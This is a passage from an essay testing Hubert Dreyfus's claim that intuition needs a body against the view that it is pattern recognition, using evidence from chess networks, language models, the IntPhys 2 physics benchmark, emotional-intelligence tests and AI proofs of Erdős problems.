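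However, human grandmasters also acquire their intuition by calculating. They work through variations for thousands of hours and gradually come to see at a glance what they once had to work out. The transformer shows that a network can turn slow calculation into fast judgement, as the Dreyfus brothers said people do. But because it learned from Stockfish's evaluations, it doesn't show that a network could develop that judgement without a reliable source of right answers, and very few jobs have anything like Stockfish.

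Another old experiment suggests that a system trained on a person's examples may end up with better judgement than that person. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from test profiles whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician he fitted a simple formula that predicted that clinician's judgements. On new cases the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula, unlike a person, gives the same answer to the same profile every time.

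### Common sense from text

Games have fixed rules, so language is a harder test of Dreyfus's argument. Current language models handle sentences like Lenat's about Mary and the dog without difficulty, although they have no bodies and nobody has given them rules for deciding what "it" refers to.

A mechanism called attention partly explains this. As a transformer processes each word, it calculates how much weight to give every earlier word, in a way it learned during training. Whether "dog" or "window" matters more therefore depends on the rest of the passage, so no separate rule about relevance is needed. The slow database is no longer a problem either, because a network of a given size does the same amount of arithmetic per word however many facts it has absorbed.

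Dreyfus had considered a similar solution and rejected it. He wrote that a system might keep statistics on which features matter in which situations, but the number of combinations would explode. He thought the brain could manage because it has hundreds of trillions of adjustable connections, far more than any foreseeable computer would have. Modern networks still have fewer connections than a brain, but they avoid the explosion because they use the same parameters for an enormous number of situations instead of storing a separate statistic for each combination.

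Dreyfus and Lenat's side disagreed about what to conclude from the case of Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described as blind from birth and unable to read braille with her hands. She had nevertheless acquired a good deal of common sense from books that people read to her. Lenat's side took this as proof that common sense doesn't require a normal body. Dreyfus replied that Madeleine still had feelings, could tell inside from outside and talked with people all the time, and that she may have needed all this to understand the books. His reply was reasonable in 1992, but language models have since learned from text without any of those advantages. Lenat's side was therefore closer to the truth, at least about the kind of common sense that people show in writing, although the method that worked was not Lenat's.

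### A sense of objects

Very young children expect an object to continue existing when hidden, keep its shape, move along a continuous path and not pass through other objects. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on these four expectations with 1,416 short videos made in a game engine, half of which show something impossible.

The design prevents the kind of shortcut in the tank story. Each scene comes in four versions. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in the way, and it either changes course or carries on. The ball should bounce off the brick if there is one and roll straight on if there isn't. The other two versions, in which it rolls through the brick or suddenly changes course without one, are impossible. A viewer can't tell whether a version is possible from the brick or the ball's path alone, and has to combine the two, often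 after something has blocked the view.

Bordes and colleagues asked language models that can process video whether each clip was physically possible. For models that only predict what a video will show next, they measured surprise, the gap between the prediction and what then appeared. If a model understands objects, this gap should be larger for impossible events. Psychologists test babies similarly, by timing how long they stare at possible and impossible events.

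| | Earlier, simpler test | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98% | 54% | 55% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87% | 58% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 54% | 53% |
| People | not tested | 96% | 92% |

Guessing would score 50% on average and would reach 55% on the 344 held-out videos only about 4% of the time, so the best models probably did better than chance, but only slightly. V-JEPA's result is the most informative, because the model is a version of the design that Yann LeCun recommends as an alternative to language models, and it had almost mastered the earlier test, which used plain scenes. It lost nearly all of that skill when the test used realistic scenery and longer interruptions to the view, which is the failure to generalise that Dreyfus predicted.

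The comparison slightly overstates how well individual people do, because each human result is the majority verdict of three viewers. If viewers make mistakes independently, a majority will be right 96% of the time even when each viewer is right only 89% of the time. On the other hand, the models' results on the main set are the best of several runs. Correcting for either of these would not close the gap of almost 40 points.

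These results are a problem for the recognition account as well. Falling and colliding objects are about as regular as anything in nature, and developers have vast amounts of video, so if intuition is only recognition, models should have learned early how objects fall and collide. A defender could say that watching doesn't provide the right feedback. Children push, drop and pour things, and see at once what their own actions did. Dreyfus himself suggested that this is why they play with blocks and water day after day. In his explanation, the body is a source of good training data, which a robot or a realistic simulation might also supply.

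The study includes no models from after mid-2025, and current ones might do much better, given how fast scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose in 2026. The videos test only whether a viewer notices an impossible event, so a system could pass and still be unable to do a physical task such as folding a shirt.

### A sense of people

Dreyfus took an example of social skill from the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu. In some societies a person who receives a gift must give one back, but returning an identical object immediately is an insult because it amounts to a refusal. The return gift must be different and come later, and people who grew up there know how different and how much later without consulting a rule. They can even invent a new kind of gift that everyone afterwards agrees was just right.

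A language model can explain the custom, since anthropologists have written about it. Models also do well on written tests of social judgement. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence, with questions such as how best to react when a colleague takes credit for your idea. The models got 81% right on average, compared with 56% for people in the studies that first validated the tests. But the questions are multiple-choice and already describe the situation in words. High scores are therefore weak evidence that a model could do what a person at a dinner has to do, which is notice tension from a tone of voice or a pause and respond within a second or two.

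Human social intuition is also less reliable than it feels. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found real skill in livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, but poor performance in personnel selectors, court judges, clinical psychologists and college admissions officers. Everyone in the second group judges people for a living, and most seldom learn how their decisions turned out. In about 20 studies that the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed in 1954, simple formulas almost always beat experts at forecasting outcomes such as whether a convict would offend again.

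For over 70 years, machines without feelings or an upbringing have beaten professionals at some judgements about people by predicting outcomes from records. A good nurse or teacher also has to calm a frightened person, and there are far fewer records from which a machine could learn that. The recognition account suggests that this is hard for machines because the records are missing. Present evidence can't show whether that is right or whether the difficulty comes from machines' lack of feelings and upbringing, as the other view holds.

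### New ideas in mathematics

Mathematics is the best place to look for creative insight in machines, because software can check whether an idea works. Much of the early evidence was poor. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of these problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". The model had found existing solutions that Bloom didn't know about. In August 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's solutions to ten open problems, and Bloom called these solutions "big news".

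Announcements like these still leave out the failures, so Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) set up a controlled test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose problems that were open in August 2026 and whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. They wrote these as 68 conjectures in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in a form that Lean could verify, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access and no human help.

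Astra solved two of the 68 problems. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts that had larger budgets and don't count towards its score. Which problems it can solve doesn't seem to depend on luck, since it succeeded in all ten of its attempts on the original two and failed in all 172 of its further attempts on 56 others.

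It is hard to judge whether 3% is a low score, because there is no human score to compare it with. Mathematicians had failed to solve most of these problems for decades, and a person who solved two of them in a week would be famous among colleagues. The score may also understate the models' ability, because a model can find a correct argument but use up its budget before it finishes translating the argument into Lean.

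One of the extra solutions concerns what Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem, from 1931. The problem is about sets of *n* whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, with enough numbers, the fraction can be as small as you like. Its proof builds a series of grids of fractions. Bloom found a more natural way to see the argument while trying to understand it.

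Whether this counts as insight depends on how novel an insight must be. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a solution to an open problem may recombine existing techniques, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. But Kahneman and Klein think that human creative insight also involves finding patterns in memory that other people miss. They cite a test in which people look for a word that links three others. Most people can find "cheese" for "cottage, Swiss, cake", but hardly anybody can quickly find "sky" for "dive, light, rocket", though everyone accepts the answer. If human insight works this way, a machine's solution could still count as insight even if it recombines existing techniques.

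Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) keeps a list of the problems solved since, with or without AI. By 29 October the list included 17 of the 68 problems, many of them solved in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. That figure isn't comparable with Astra's two, because the list has no limit on budget or number of attempts and doesn't count failures. Still, a quarter of the problems in a set that Bloom had picked for its difficulty were solved in about two months. Adamczewski and Bloom also mention a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. Levent Alpöge presented it in July 2026 and said it was discovered using Claude Fable 5. Results like these make it very hard to defend a general claim that machines can't have mathematical insight.

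Finding good questions is a different skill, and this benchmark doesn't test it. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his work, discovering the crucial intermediate statements is often much harder than proving them. The recognition account explains why machines might lag here. A model can use Lean to check a proof within minutes, but mathematicians may take ten years to decide whether a question was worth asking.

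### Whether bodies and feelings matter

The evidence suggests that a body matters less for some kinds of intuition than Dreyfus thought. Systems without bodies play Go better than any human, resolve ambiguous sentences and settle problems that Erdős posed. The lack of a body might explain failures mainly in physical intuition. Even there, nobody has shown whether a machine needs its own body or only a lot of data from other bodies, such as recordings of robots at work.

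Reinforcement learning also needs a measure of success, which is harder to define in life than in a game with a score. Dreyfus wrote that no simple rule determines how satisfying each action in life would be, and that people don't need one because they sense this directly through their needs and emotions. Developers partly get around this problem by asking people to compare pairs of answers, training a second network to predict which answer people will prefer, and using its predictions as the reward. The model learns to produce answers those people would approve of, but the reward still depends on human feelings.

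A model whose reward comes from people's past opinions may fail when the world changes. Dreyfus gave the example of the 1973 oil crisis, when the right responses changed so suddenly that even the experts who might have retrained a network didn't know them. A person in such a crisis feels its effects and can learn from them before anyone has worked out the correct answer. The model has no such guide until somebody updates its reward. Human experts also do badly in unfamiliar situations, as Kahneman and Klein point out, so the machine is at a disadvantage, but the problem isn't unique to machines.

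Whether a machine feels anything itself is a separate question, as with Searle's room. None of the results above required anyone to settle it.

### What would count against each side

The view that intuition needs a body would be very hard to defend if a model trained only on text and video scored as well as people on the held-out part of IntPhys 2 and on later tests with unfamiliar scenes. A similar result in live conversation would be even stronger evidence against it, for instance if experienced nurses couldn't tell a model's handling of distressed patients from a colleague's. A strong performance by a robot with years of practice would be much weaker evidence, since Dreyfus could say that the robot had acquired a body and a situation.

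The recognition account would be hard to defend if machines kept failing in domains that meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Everyday physics is the clearest such domain. If developers train models on far more video and add millions of hours of robot practice, but scores are still near 60% in the late 2030s, then human intuition about physics must involve more than stored patterns and feedback. HLMI and FAOL would then be much less likely by 2066. The likelihood of LEAP's AGI would fall less, though some desk jobs, such as engineering design, also depend on knowing how objects behave.

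Proofs are now a poor way to decide between the two views on creative insight, since both sides have to accept that machines can find them. A better test is whether mathematicians start working on questions generated by a machine and continue because the questions turn out to be fruitful.
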